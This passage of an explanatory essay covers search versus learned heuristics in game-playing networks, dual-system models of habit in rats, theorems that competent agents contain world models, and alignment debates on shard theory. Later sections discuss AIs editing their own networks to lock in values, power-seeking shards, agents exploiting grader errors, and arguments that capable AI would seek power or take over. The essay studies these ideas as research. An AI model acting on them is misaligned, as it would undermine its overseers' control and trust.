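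After 40 days of this training, Silver and colleagues compared the network alone with the full program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75 percent of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Search therefore added 2,130 points, even though the network had already learned a great deal from millions of games played with search.

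Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's skill a network could learn from a very large set of examples. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that uses search, evaluate every legal move in each position for up to 50 milliseconds, producing about 15 billion evaluations. They then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the evaluation from the position and the move. To play, the program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It runs no explicit search, but that doesn't settle whether the network looks ahead internally.

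Memorisation can't explain how well this worked. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions in the test puzzles appeared in the training data, but the largest network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. It also earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess.

A tournament among programs showed that they played worse without search. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, the middle column gives the result when the program used only its network's estimate of who is winning. The tournament ratings are not comparable with the rating against people.

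| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest transformer | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | not tested | 2711 |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. The transformer finished 412 points behind the engine it was trained to imitate. Doubling its size from 136 to 270 million parameters had added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether further scaling would close the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the other programs receive the history of the game, while the transformer receives little beyond the current board.

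The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Its training data counted every forced win as a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the program could switch back and forth between plans, giving it more chances to blunder. For games on Lichess, its developers had Stockfish check the five best moves and choose one when all five scored above 99 percent. The program therefore had some help from search in its easiest positions when it earned its grandmaster rating.

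Later work tested searchless networks further from their training data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the largest transformer is rated 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The pieces move the same way in both games, so a world model of ordinary chess carries over almost unchanged, but many learned judgements about good positions don't. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) is more favourable to heuristics. It trained a searchless transformer with the newer Stockfish 17 as its teacher and found compositionality, meaning that the network could recombine knowledge of familiar parts in unfamiliar positions. The two findings are compatible, because a network can recombine what it has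 learned well enough to play sensibly and still lose much of its strength.

### How habit and planning could share control

Animals can use both planning and habit. The rats that pressed a lever for sugar pellets seem to have planned at first and acted from habit after long practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). In their model, the brain has a planner, which they associated with the prefrontal cortex, and a store of cached values, which they associated with the dorsolateral striatum. Both systems estimate how likely an action is to lead to reward and track how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the brain uses the less uncertain estimate.

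The planner learns faster because one new experience can change its predictions everywhere. But planning introduces its own errors because an animal can't follow every branch, and these errors add up with each step of search. Reading a cached value adds almost no error. The model also assumes that the world may change, so old experience gradually counts for less and neither system becomes fully certain.

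Control can pass from one system to the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. The planner's uncertainty is 0.02 plus 0.01 for each step of search, while the cache's falls from 0.06 early in training to 0.035 after long practice. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.04, and the planner controls pressing early in training but loses control later. Entering the food tray is one step from the food, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.03, and the planner keeps control throughout.

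Daw and colleagues' simulations of their model showed the same pattern, which matched the behaviour of rats. The model also explained why rats that could perform two different actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to changes in a food's value, even after long training. In the model, experience was spread over more actions, so the cache never had enough data on any of them to take over from the planner.

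Brain lesion studies in rats support the idea of two separate systems. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, rats keep adjusting to changes in the food's value even after long training. After damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, they fail to adjust even after moderate training. The evidence on how uncertainty determines which system controls behavior is weaker. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of results rather than exact response rates. In the rat experiment they used, the effect of being close to the food was significant only when they pooled the intact animals with two lesion groups.

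In this account both systems pursue the same ends. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer likes is acting on an out-of-date cached value, not on a second set of values that favours the food. This complicates the evidence for shards. Suppose new wallpaper makes a room look unfamiliar, so an agent switches from habit to planning. It may then choose differently, even though the wallpaper affects no outcome and its planner's objective is fixed. An experimenter could mistake that change for evidence of model B.

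### A learned switch between reacting and planning

In a paper published in July 2026, Labiosa and Hanna trained an artificial agent to choose between reacting and planning. The agent has a reactive policy, which picks actions without planning, and a planner that can look a short, medium or long way ahead. A third component, the switch, learns by reinforcement which of them to use. It is trained to minimize the total time the agent spends planning and acting to reach the goal.

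The reactive policy consists of four neural networks trained to copy the planner on half of the tasks. On the other half, they were more likely to give uncertain or conflicting answers. The switch receives this uncertainty as a number, along with the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and its last four observations, which can reveal that the agent is stuck. It doesn't observe the world directly, because it might then fail in unfamiliar situations for the same reason as the reactive policy.

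Labiosa and Hanna compared the switch with agents that always reacted and agents that always planned to the same depth. The table gives the average time per episode, with planning at α = 0.5, so lower is better.

| Task | Learned switch | Always react | Best fixed planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push, a small Sokoban | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| DoorKey, a gridworld with a locked door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
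| Fetch, a robot arm among obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Navigation, with continuous movement | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The switch did best in all five tasks, though only narrowly in DoorKey and Navigation. Box Push was the only task where mistakes couldn't be undone. There, always planning a short way ahead had a cost of 306.1, more than twice that of never planning, because the puzzle takes longer sequences of moves than a shallow search can find. Without the uncertainty signal, the switch's cost in Box Push rose from 24.3 to 73.9.

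The switch used the reactive policy more often when that policy had trained on more tasks, and stopped planning once the policy had trained on all of them. A larger penalty on planning also made the switch favor the reactive policy, even though that policy sometimes chose badly. Adding a little randomness to the agent's actions raised the share of reactive choices from about 45 to 70 percent and cut the share of long plans from about 20 to 5 percent. The agent carried out each plan to the end without checking the result, so one random step could spoil the rest of the plan.

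In the last experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves while the switch was training. Labiosa and Hanna ran it on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, and in all three the agent gradually stopped planning. AlphaGo Zero's search also trained its network, but here the training data from search made the reactive policy good enough to act alone.

The planner had a perfect world model and an environment that did not change while it planned. Few real tasks offer these conditions. The experiments also used few tasks, with 20 object arrangements in each environment and five pairs of start and goal for each maze. A reactive policy can learn that many cases individually. It could not do so in the grid with 1.1 trillion layouts, where the agent could stop planning only if the planner's moves followed a rule compact enough for the networks to learn.

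## What broad competence implies about an agent's world model

Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner a world model. An agent that learns by trial and error isn't given one, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it needs one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough set of multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment, however it was trained. For this broad class of agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

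### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change over time, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The five-cell corridor qualifies if the run continues after the agent enters cell 5. Sokoban doesn't qualify, because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments where mistakes can be permanent, which is where search helps most.

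The agent is a deterministic *goal-conditioned policy*, which chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A compound goal consists of several alternative sequences. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

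For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)*P*, where *P* is the probability that the best possible agent would achieve that goal. This bounds the agent's *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance.

Write *q* for the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and put a hat on the estimate of it. The agent's policy alone then determines estimates that satisfy

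$$|\hat{q}-q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,q\,(1-q)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The possible error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals.

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof is a procedure that an experimenter could carry out. Suppose cell 3 of the corridor is icy, so that going right takes the agent to cell 4 with 70 percent probability and otherwise leaves it where it is. The experimenter can see what the agent does but doesn't know this probability.

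The experimenter gives the agent a compound goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent has to try going right from cell 3 ten times, walking back whenever it gets through. If its first move is to the right, it must succeed at most *k* times, and if its first move is to the left, more than *k* times. The first move doesn't count as an attempt and only determines which condition the agent has to meet.

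After that, the agent can't improve its odds. It has to go right on every attempt, and it has unlimited time to get back to cell 3. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| Threshold *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7% | 95.3% | left |
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | left |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | left |
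| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | right |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | right |
| 9 | 97.2% | 2.8% | right |

As the experimenter raises *k*, the best possible agent switches from left to right at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the range narrows to about 0.694–0.704.

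An agent that achieves every goal at least 80 percent as often as the best agent still has to switch at 7, because taking the worse side at 6 or 7 would put it below 80 percent. If it only has to do half as well as the best agent, it can take either side at both thresholds. Its first move to the right could then come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

Repeating this for every combination of cell, move and next cell recovers the rules of the whole corridor. There are 50 combinations, and testing ten thresholds for each takes 500 goals. The proof requires the agent to be competent only on goals like these, although the theorem as stated covers every goal up to depth *n*.

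Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first move and two for each attempt. At that depth, the formula guarantees a perfect agent's estimate for the icy cell only to within 0.145. Getting within 0.05 takes 105 attempts if δ is 0.2, and 840 if δ is 0.9. So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on long enough goals must encode an accurate model. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With 105 attempts and δ at 0.2, the estimate for a transition with a probability of 1 percent can be off by 1.1 percentage points, so the agent might not know that the transition exists.

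The result is different for agents that handle only immediate goals, where the desired state has to follow the first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind has a policy from which no limits on any transition probability can be derived. To reach cell 4 at the next step, such an agent only has to know that going right gives it the best chance, and it makes the same move whether that chance is 70 percent or 99 percent.

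Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. At the greatest goal depth they tested, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked when average regret was low. These agents were designed to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment supports the extraction procedure but doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model acquires one.

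### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to agents whose choices are partly random. The experimenter looks for the threshold at which the more probable first move changes. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would carry no information about the world. The guarantee is also looser. For the icy cell with 105 attempts and δ at 0.2, the possible error rises from 0.05 to 0.078.

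Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent sees the full state. Suppose all five cells look identical. The agent can't tell when it is in cell 3, but if it moves at random forever, it will eventually make all ten attempts. The goals have no deadline, so moving at random after the first move is optimal, and the agent needs to know about the ice only to choose that first move. Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating goals in terms of the true cells. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, which are the same in every cell, the agent could act optimally without knowing anything about how the corridor works.

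Other work ties the recovered model more closely to what an agent can observe. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the agent's future observations. They assume that the environment can be reset, which lets an experimenter recreate a history and question the agent again. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that such agents also need memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly on at least one. Nayebi's theorems require low regret only on average over the test goals, which is close to what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment.

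Cifuentes's third extension requires a less general agent, because its goals have only two alternatives. In the icy cell, the experimenter could offer a choice between succeeding several times in a row and slipping once. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance of a slip, but four have a probability of only 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to a slip and a slip to four successes. Those two choices place the probability of success on each attempt between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-attempt bets gave. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√*n*.

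### What follows for models A, B and C

Taken literally, the theorem doesn't rule out model A, the agent with only cached heuristics. A table could list the right first move for each of the 500 corridor goals, alongside stored routes back to each cell. An experimenter could read the 70 percent off this table, so the table would encode a world model in the theorem's sense. But the agent would only look up moves and never predict where they lead.

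Broad competence makes a lookup table implausible. The corridor has ten cell-move pairs, which form 1,024 possible sets, and any set can be a sub-goal. There are more than a million ordered sequences of two sub-goals, and a compound goal can offer any selection of these sequences as alternatives. No agent could store an answer for every compound goal. To do well on new goals, it has to derive answers from something more compact, which the theorem implies must encode the transition probabilities. That counts against general agents relying only on cached heuristics. Richens and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no model-free path to such agents. This is right if it means that the finished agent must encode a model, but the theorem doesn't rule out model-free training as a way to produce that model.

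The argument is much weaker for narrow agents. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) objects that the theorem's goals are unnatural and instead considers an agent that maximises a single reward. Suppose an observer knows only that an environment has five states and two actions, and considers all transition rules equally likely. Learning the optimal policy for one reward function then gives the observer exactly 5 bits of information, enough to pick one policy out of 32. A full description of the environment takes 40 separate probabilities. So a baby that only grabs juice in front of it, as in the first stage of shard theory's story, could do very well with almost no world model.

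Between these extremes, an agent may need a model of only part of its world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents which achieve a range of goals stated in language must have partial world models, covering the states and actions relevant to those goals. Nayebi similarly argues that no theorem of this type can show that an agent's memory must separate situations its goals never require it to distinguish. If an agent's shards have made it competent only in kitchens, the partial-model theorem gives no reason to expect it to model the garden well.

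Even a general agent may not use its model to search. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. For the bets in the icy cell, a network could store the number 0.7, compare it with the threshold and make its first move. Random movement is good enough after that, so the agent never has to compare routes. A network could also learn the comparison as an amortised function, much as the chess transformer learned to score moves without explicit search.

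The theorem also doesn't establish what the agent values, which is where models B and C differ. Two agents could both switch at 7 but behave differently after each successful move, which leaves them in cell 4. The first always goes straight back to cell 3. The second does the same when a lamp is dark, but detours to cell 5 when the lamp is lit, although the lamp affects nothing else. Because there is no deadline, the detour doesn't reduce the agent's chance of success, so both agents are optimal by the theorem's standard. The second agent's evaluation changes with context, as in model B, but the experimenter could never detect this from the bets.

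The bets also rely on the agent pursuing whatever goal it is given. Turner's diamond AI might know exactly how slippery the cell is and still ignore the bet because it would rather look for diamonds. The procedure would then underestimate its knowledge. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for agents that have a good model but plan badly, and note that probing a network's activations may succeed where their method fails.

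Probing can also mislead in the other direction. Nayebi shows that if the right bet on the same question changes between two hidden conditions, a competent agent's memory has to track which condition holds. If the floor were icy only while the lamp was lit, even an agent with a fixed objective would need to represent the lamp to predict its own moves. A lamp detector inside a network is therefore weak evidence for model B unless the experimenter knows that the lamp doesn't affect what happens.

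## Whether shards would turn into a single-goal planner

An agent could be driven by shards for part of its life and later become a planner that serves one fixed objective in every situation. Several alignment researchers expect this of any sufficiently capable agent. They see shards as a middle stage between reflexes like a baby's and that kind of planner. If they are right, we can't infer much from finding shards in an agent today about how it will choose after more training.

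Thane Ruthenis, who argued for this view in 2022, accepted much of shard theory as a description of the middle stage. Turner's diamond story ends with a single utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what drives the change, how far it goes and which early values survive it.

### Shards that keep their rivals inactive

One proposed mechanism is the takeover in Chan's fifth thesis, in which an agentic health shard keeps the sweets shard from getting reward. This works only while the agent is still learning, because an idle shard doesn't weaken and only falls behind as other shards get stronger. Chan suggested that regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, might remove the idle shard. If developers stop training before that happens, the sweets shard will still be at its old strength when the agent passes a sweet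 shop.

An unintended shard can also take control. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner considers an AI whose diamond shard governs it throughout training, but that later meets situations that activate its power-seeking shard more strongly. The power-seeking shard could then bid for a quick change to the AI that makes this advantage permanent. Turner supposes that the AI foresees this and protects itself, perhaps by capping how strongly each shard can activate and by restoring an earlier copy if its values drift. Both precautions require an AI that can edit its own network.

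Shard theory doesn't explain how reinforcement would produce a shard that behaves strategically everywhere. Avoiding one sweet shop could be a simple habit, but to suppress its rivals in general, a shard would have to identify the plans that will activate them, even in unfamiliar situations. Chan's thesis asserts that some shards develop this ability.

### Working out what a heuristic was for

Ruthenis thought that the planner, rather than any one shard, would take over. In one example, someone with a shard that steers them away from spiders accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. They don't picture the night in detail, so they don't predict any spiders, and they have never done anything similar, so they haven't learned to associate the plan with spiders. The shard therefore doesn't bid against the plan, and they wake up with a spider on their nose.

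A more mature planner would study its own past choices and conclude that it values avoiding spiders. It would store this as an explicit goal and check every plan against it, including plans unlike any that shaped the shard. From then on, the planner would set its own goals, and the shard's activity would hardly affect its choices.

A defender of shard theory rejected the idea of a planner separate from the shards. The defender argued that an agent plans by feeding its shards' output back in as input, much as a language model produces a long text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The spider shard responds whenever the concept of a spider is active in a thought, whether the agent sees the spider or imagines it. An explicit check couldn't replace the shard, because an agent that found spiders in its plan would carry on anyway unless something in the agent disfavored spiders.

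That reply shows that some evaluation must remain, but that evaluation could use a stored goal. Ruthenis's account also has a gap, because a planner could learn what its shards tend to bring about without adopting that as a goal for every situation. When the defender pressed this point, Ruthenis wasn't sure how the drive to adopt such goals would arise, and suggested that it might come just from pressure towards consistent choice.

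People can act on desires they don't feel at the time. Someone with nausea may order a cake for next week even though the thought of eating it repels them. Ruthenis took this as a sign that a system is planning around predicted desires. But another present motive, such as wanting to be a sensible person, could also outweigh the nausea, in which case model B fits just as well.

It is also unclear which goal the planner should infer. Fleeing from spiders fits "avoid spiders", "avoid bites" and "avoid fright", but these goals would lead to different behavior around a harmless spider, a wasp or a horror film. Ruthenis agreed that the final objective could differ greatly from the original shards. For example, a kind person might combine several ordinary moral values into utilitarianism and then do extreme things in its name. The defender guessed, without offering data, that this is rare even among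 philosophically minded people, who mostly add new justifications to their old motives. Ruthenis replied, also without data, that most people don't take their conclusions seriously but a superintelligence would.

### Fewer and broader values

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes another way values could become more unified. Ngo defines value systematisation as learning to represent earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physicists treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

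A shift to a single goal can leave a strong shard with almost no influence. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever that is useful. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world.

Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. Neural network training favours simple solutions, but it also changes a network in small steps. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, since they have less need to limit their size and data use. He also describes an opposite process, value concretisation. If an AI values acquiring resources and is then trained only in environments where money is the sole resource, it may keep valuing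 money but lose the broader value.

Ngo calls his account very speculative. He warns against generalising from moral philosophy to AI, because people have a strong urge to systematise their morals but almost none to systematise their taste in food.

A commenter who had once held nearly the same view asked why an agent would replace its values. If it cares about three things for their own sake, a simpler value that accounts for all three is at most a convenient shortcut. An agent that cares only about Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy without coming to care about everyone else, because improving the economy is easier to plan for.

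Ngo answered that the original values are often too poorly defined to keep. Someone with a rule against lying and a rule against causing harm may have no procedure for deciding what to do when the rules conflict, or what counts as a lie. A broader value supplies that procedure. Another reader asked why the person couldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Model B resolves conflicts this way, through the weights, so Ngo's argument works only if there is some reason to think this is a defect.

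### Paying to walk in a circle

The usual reason to expect shards to turn into a single-goal planner is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences shift. Suppose an agent can move between a red, a green and a blue room, and pays one coin per move. Each room activates a different mixture of shards, so the agent values the rooms differently depending on where it is. The table gives the values in coins.

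| The agent is in | Value of red | Value of green | Value of blue | It moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 3 | green |
| Green | 3 | 0 | 4 | blue |
| Blue | 4 | 3 | 0 | red |

In the red room, moving to green is worth 4 − 1 = 3 coins, moving to blue is worth 2 and staying is worth nothing. The agent moves to green, then to blue, then back to red. It has paid three coins to return to where it started, and whoever collects the fare can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

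A fixed ranking stops the loss. If the agent values red at 0, green at 2 and blue at 4 wherever it is, it goes straight to blue and stays there, paying at most one coin. This agent fits model C.

An agent whose values shift can also stop losing coins if it remembers which rooms it has left and never returns to them. Starting in red, it moves to green and then to blue, paying two coins in total, and stays there because the rule bars both other rooms. Judged by its values in the red room, it is better off than if it had stayed, because blue is worth 3 and the moves cost 2. An agent with the same rule ends in red if it starts in green, and in green if it starts in blue. No fixed ranking of the rooms produces all three results.

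Under this rule, the agent ends up in a room that it would pay to leave, but it no longer loses endlessly, and its values still depend on where it is. A fixed objective could describe this agent only by counting its past moves as part of the outcome, which model C doesn't allow.

Foresight also helps. Suppose the agent knows that it has ten chances to move, can predict how its values will shift, and cares only about where it ends up. In the red room, it knows that moving to green now would lead it to move to blue later. It does better to wait and move to green at its last chance, for one coin in total.

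In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more general criticism, of alignment writers' frequent appeals to *coherence theorems*. These theorems supposedly prove that an agent must maximise the expected value of some utility function or else accept avoidable losses. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. Thornley pointed out that the theorem assumes those conditions and contains nothing about losses.

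Money pumps are separate arguments meant to show that an agent which breaks the conditions will lose money. Thornley thinks they fail for completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can't rank the red room against the green one, and adding a coin to either doesn't change that. It might trade red with a coin for green, then trade green for red without the coin. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second trade, although it still can't rank red and green.

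### Why shards might agree to merge

Merging could benefit shards even if nobody exploits the agent. Suppose the baby with the juice and company shards has the pouch in full view half the time and hears the adult singing the other half. Its weights shift with the situation, so it goes to the pouch when the pouch is in view and to the adult when it hears singing. On average, it gets 0.5 units of juice and 0.5 units of company. With both weights fixed at 2, it would always take the pouch to the adult and get more of both, with 0.6 units of juice and 0.7 of company.

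A standard result about convex sets makes this general. Let *Vᵢ*(π) be the average result for shard *i* when the agent follows policy π. Suppose no available policy would improve the result for one shard without worsening it for another. As long as the agent can also choose between policies at random, there are fixed weights λᵢ, none of them negative and at least one positive, for which π maximises

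$$\sum_i \lambda_i V_i(\pi)$$

An agent that has used up every such joint gain therefore behaves like a model C agent. This is the best argument for convergence, but it requires each shard to value its results in the same way everywhere. If the baby enjoys juice more when the pouch is in view, fixed weights could make it worse off. The argument also requires the agent to compare entire policies and then stick to one. When the pouch is in full view, crawling to it scores 3 and the compromise only 2.5, so the baby would have to overrule its own evaluation to stick to the compromise.

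Turner's AI avoids this difficulty by rewriting itself. When a reader asked whether shard-based agents would generally end up maximising expected utility, Turner agreed that a wide range of them would, though he thought this a fairly mild claim. In his example, an agent has one shard that values dogs and another that values diamonds. Daydreaming about dogs at work leaves it with fewer of both, so both shards favour a policy that prevents the daydreaming. But the agent has little reason to work out a consistent policy for situations it never expects to meet. The reader replied that shards may not be clever enough to choose a good utility function, and that competition could push AIs into becoming maximisers before they are ready.

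### The dispute over the diamond AI

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that Turner's AI would end up making diamonds. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he argued that rewarding a robot only for approaching diamonds would never teach it to think. Harder tasks would, but they would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected any diamond goal to come with similar goals, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds.

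Soares's main objection is that Turner's proposal gives no argument that an AI reflecting on its own values would end up maximising diamonds. People who care about those in front of them, for example, may still be able to drop a bomb on a distant city. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The stronger feeling doesn't necessarily win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking an opposing group and feel only slight unease about it, yet side with the unease after reflection.

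Turner replied under Soares's post that his training plan already included tasks such as chess and difficult mazes. He agreed that other shards would form, and that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the main ways his plan could fail. He argued that when an agent reflects on itself, it uses its existing shards to judge any change, including changes to those shards. An AI that decides mainly by how many diamonds it expects would therefore reject a utility function without diamonds, because it would predict that adopting it leads to fewer diamonds. He also said he was aiming for an AI that makes many diamonds among other things, and thought a pure diamond maximiser would be extremely hard to get.

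In the case of the person who enjoys mockery, Turner thought a shard is at risk when it directly opposes other powerful shards. A diamond shard and a power-seeking shard compete only for materials and energy, which they could divide.

Turner's argument works if the diamond shard is strong, active at the time of reflection and able to use accurate predictions. Soares's objections are mostly reasons to doubt that these conditions will hold. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, only the shards active when the final agreement is made take part in it, so the outcome could depend on where the AI happens to be at that moment. If the baby fixed its weights while the pouch was in view, they would stay at 3 for juice and 1 for company, and it would crawl to the pouch every time.

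One commenter expected the surviving shards to be those most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as a shard for seeking power. The rest of the mind would then plan around an urge such as eating ice cream on sight. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the AI when its reflections favour diamonds. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* says that the right shards could in principle form before an agent locks in its values, but that researchers probably won't learn how to arrange this in time.

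### Searching for a grader's mistakes

Turner also objects to one kind of single-goal planner, an agent that aims for a high score from an internal grader. The grader evaluates plans, for example by estimating how many diamonds each will produce. Every realistic grader makes mistakes, so an agent that aims for the score itself has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

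Even an agent with no wish to fool its grader will tend to choose overrated plans. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's random errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If the agent compares ten plans, the one with the top score is overrated by about 1.5 points on average. This rises to 3.2 points with a thousand plans and 4.9 with a million.

In a footnote to the diamond proposal, Turner argues that shard agents wouldn't look for such errors on purpose. His example is a plan to find some input that makes him evaluate his life as full of time with friends. He predicts that the plan would leave him daydreaming alone, so his friendship shard bids against it. He accepts that agents may pick plans they overrate by accident, but doesn't expect this to have a strong effect.

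This answer works for model C too. A planner with a fixed objective about actual diamonds would also predict that fooling its grader produces no diamonds. And a model B agent that compared a million plans would favour those its summed bids mistakenly overrate, just as a model C agent favours those its objective overrates. Turner's objection therefore counts against wanting a high score and searching very broadly, but not against having one goal. People are vulnerable to such errors too. When a critic brought up religion as an example, Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought.

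Ruthenis's planner doesn't search every plan, because it counts time and mental effort as part of the problem. Turner remained wary of any model that includes finding the optimum. Ruthenis also replied that the objection explains why a single-goal planner would be dangerous to its builders, but doesn't show that training would avoid producing one. Ruthenis argued that if a more single-minded part of a network earns more reward, training will keep strengthening it, whatever it does later. The argument holds if single-mindedness does earn more reward, but Ruthenis gave no evidence of this from trained networks.

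### Power and consequentialism

The argument resumed in 2026 over Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, criticised predictions that AI will inevitably seek power. He thought they tacitly assumed that a model pursues one narrow goal in a consequentialist way. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex than that.

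One commenter answered that consequentialism is powerful however a particular AI is designed. They argued that power-seeking and optimisation help to explain economies, markets, biology and computer security, and that current AIs show little of either because they aren't yet very capable. In their view, even if someone built a powerful AI without these tendencies, someone else could build a stronger one that had them.

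Another commenter contrasted two programming agents. An agent that looks for the actions most likely to get the software written may notice that taking over the world is one of them. An agent with "shaped cognition" has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code, and it could understand the argument for taking over the world without being persuaded by it. People seem to use both kinds of thinking. Reaching the Moon required working out consequences, but experts in many fields see the right move without doing so. The commenter thought that language models relied mainly on shaped cognition and might continue to do so.

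The commenter who had stressed the power of consequentialism found ordinary human examples uninformative and recommended looking at fierce competition with few limits on time or resources. The commenter also said there was a strong argument against expecting AI to stay as it was, but didn't give it. Another participant asked what evidence connected the success of utility theory in economics to claims about real agents, which never fully optimise anything.

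The gains from search in Go and chess support part of the case, but agents that fit model B can search too. A programming agent could forecast the effects of every change to its code without any of its shards bidding to take over the world. The claim that competition will favour single-goal planners also requires that fixed objectives outperform shifting ones. The baby's gain from fixed weights shows how that could be true, but nobody in the exchange showed that real AIs lose enough from shifting values for competition to remove them.

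## How to build a gridworld test that separates the hypotheses

Neither side of the argument over convergence had measured how much a trained agent's values shift with context. Two kinds of test in a small gridworld are enough to measure this and to find out whether the agent predicts outcomes. In a *revaluation test*, the experimenter changes a reward or a route, lets the agent discover the change only at that location, and then checks whether its choices elsewhere change. In a *context test*, the experimenter changes a feature that doesn't affect any outcome and checks whether the agent's choice changes.

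Revaluation tests separate planners from agents that have only cached heuristics (model A). The context test separates planners whose values shift with the situation (model B) from planners with a fixed objective (model C). An experimenter needs both kinds of test, because cached heuristics can respond to context too.

### A junction with two one-way branches

The agent starts at a junction, J, and can go left or right:

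```
[pays 4] L4 ← L3 ← L2 ← L1 ← J → R1 → R2 → R3 → R4 [pays 2]
```

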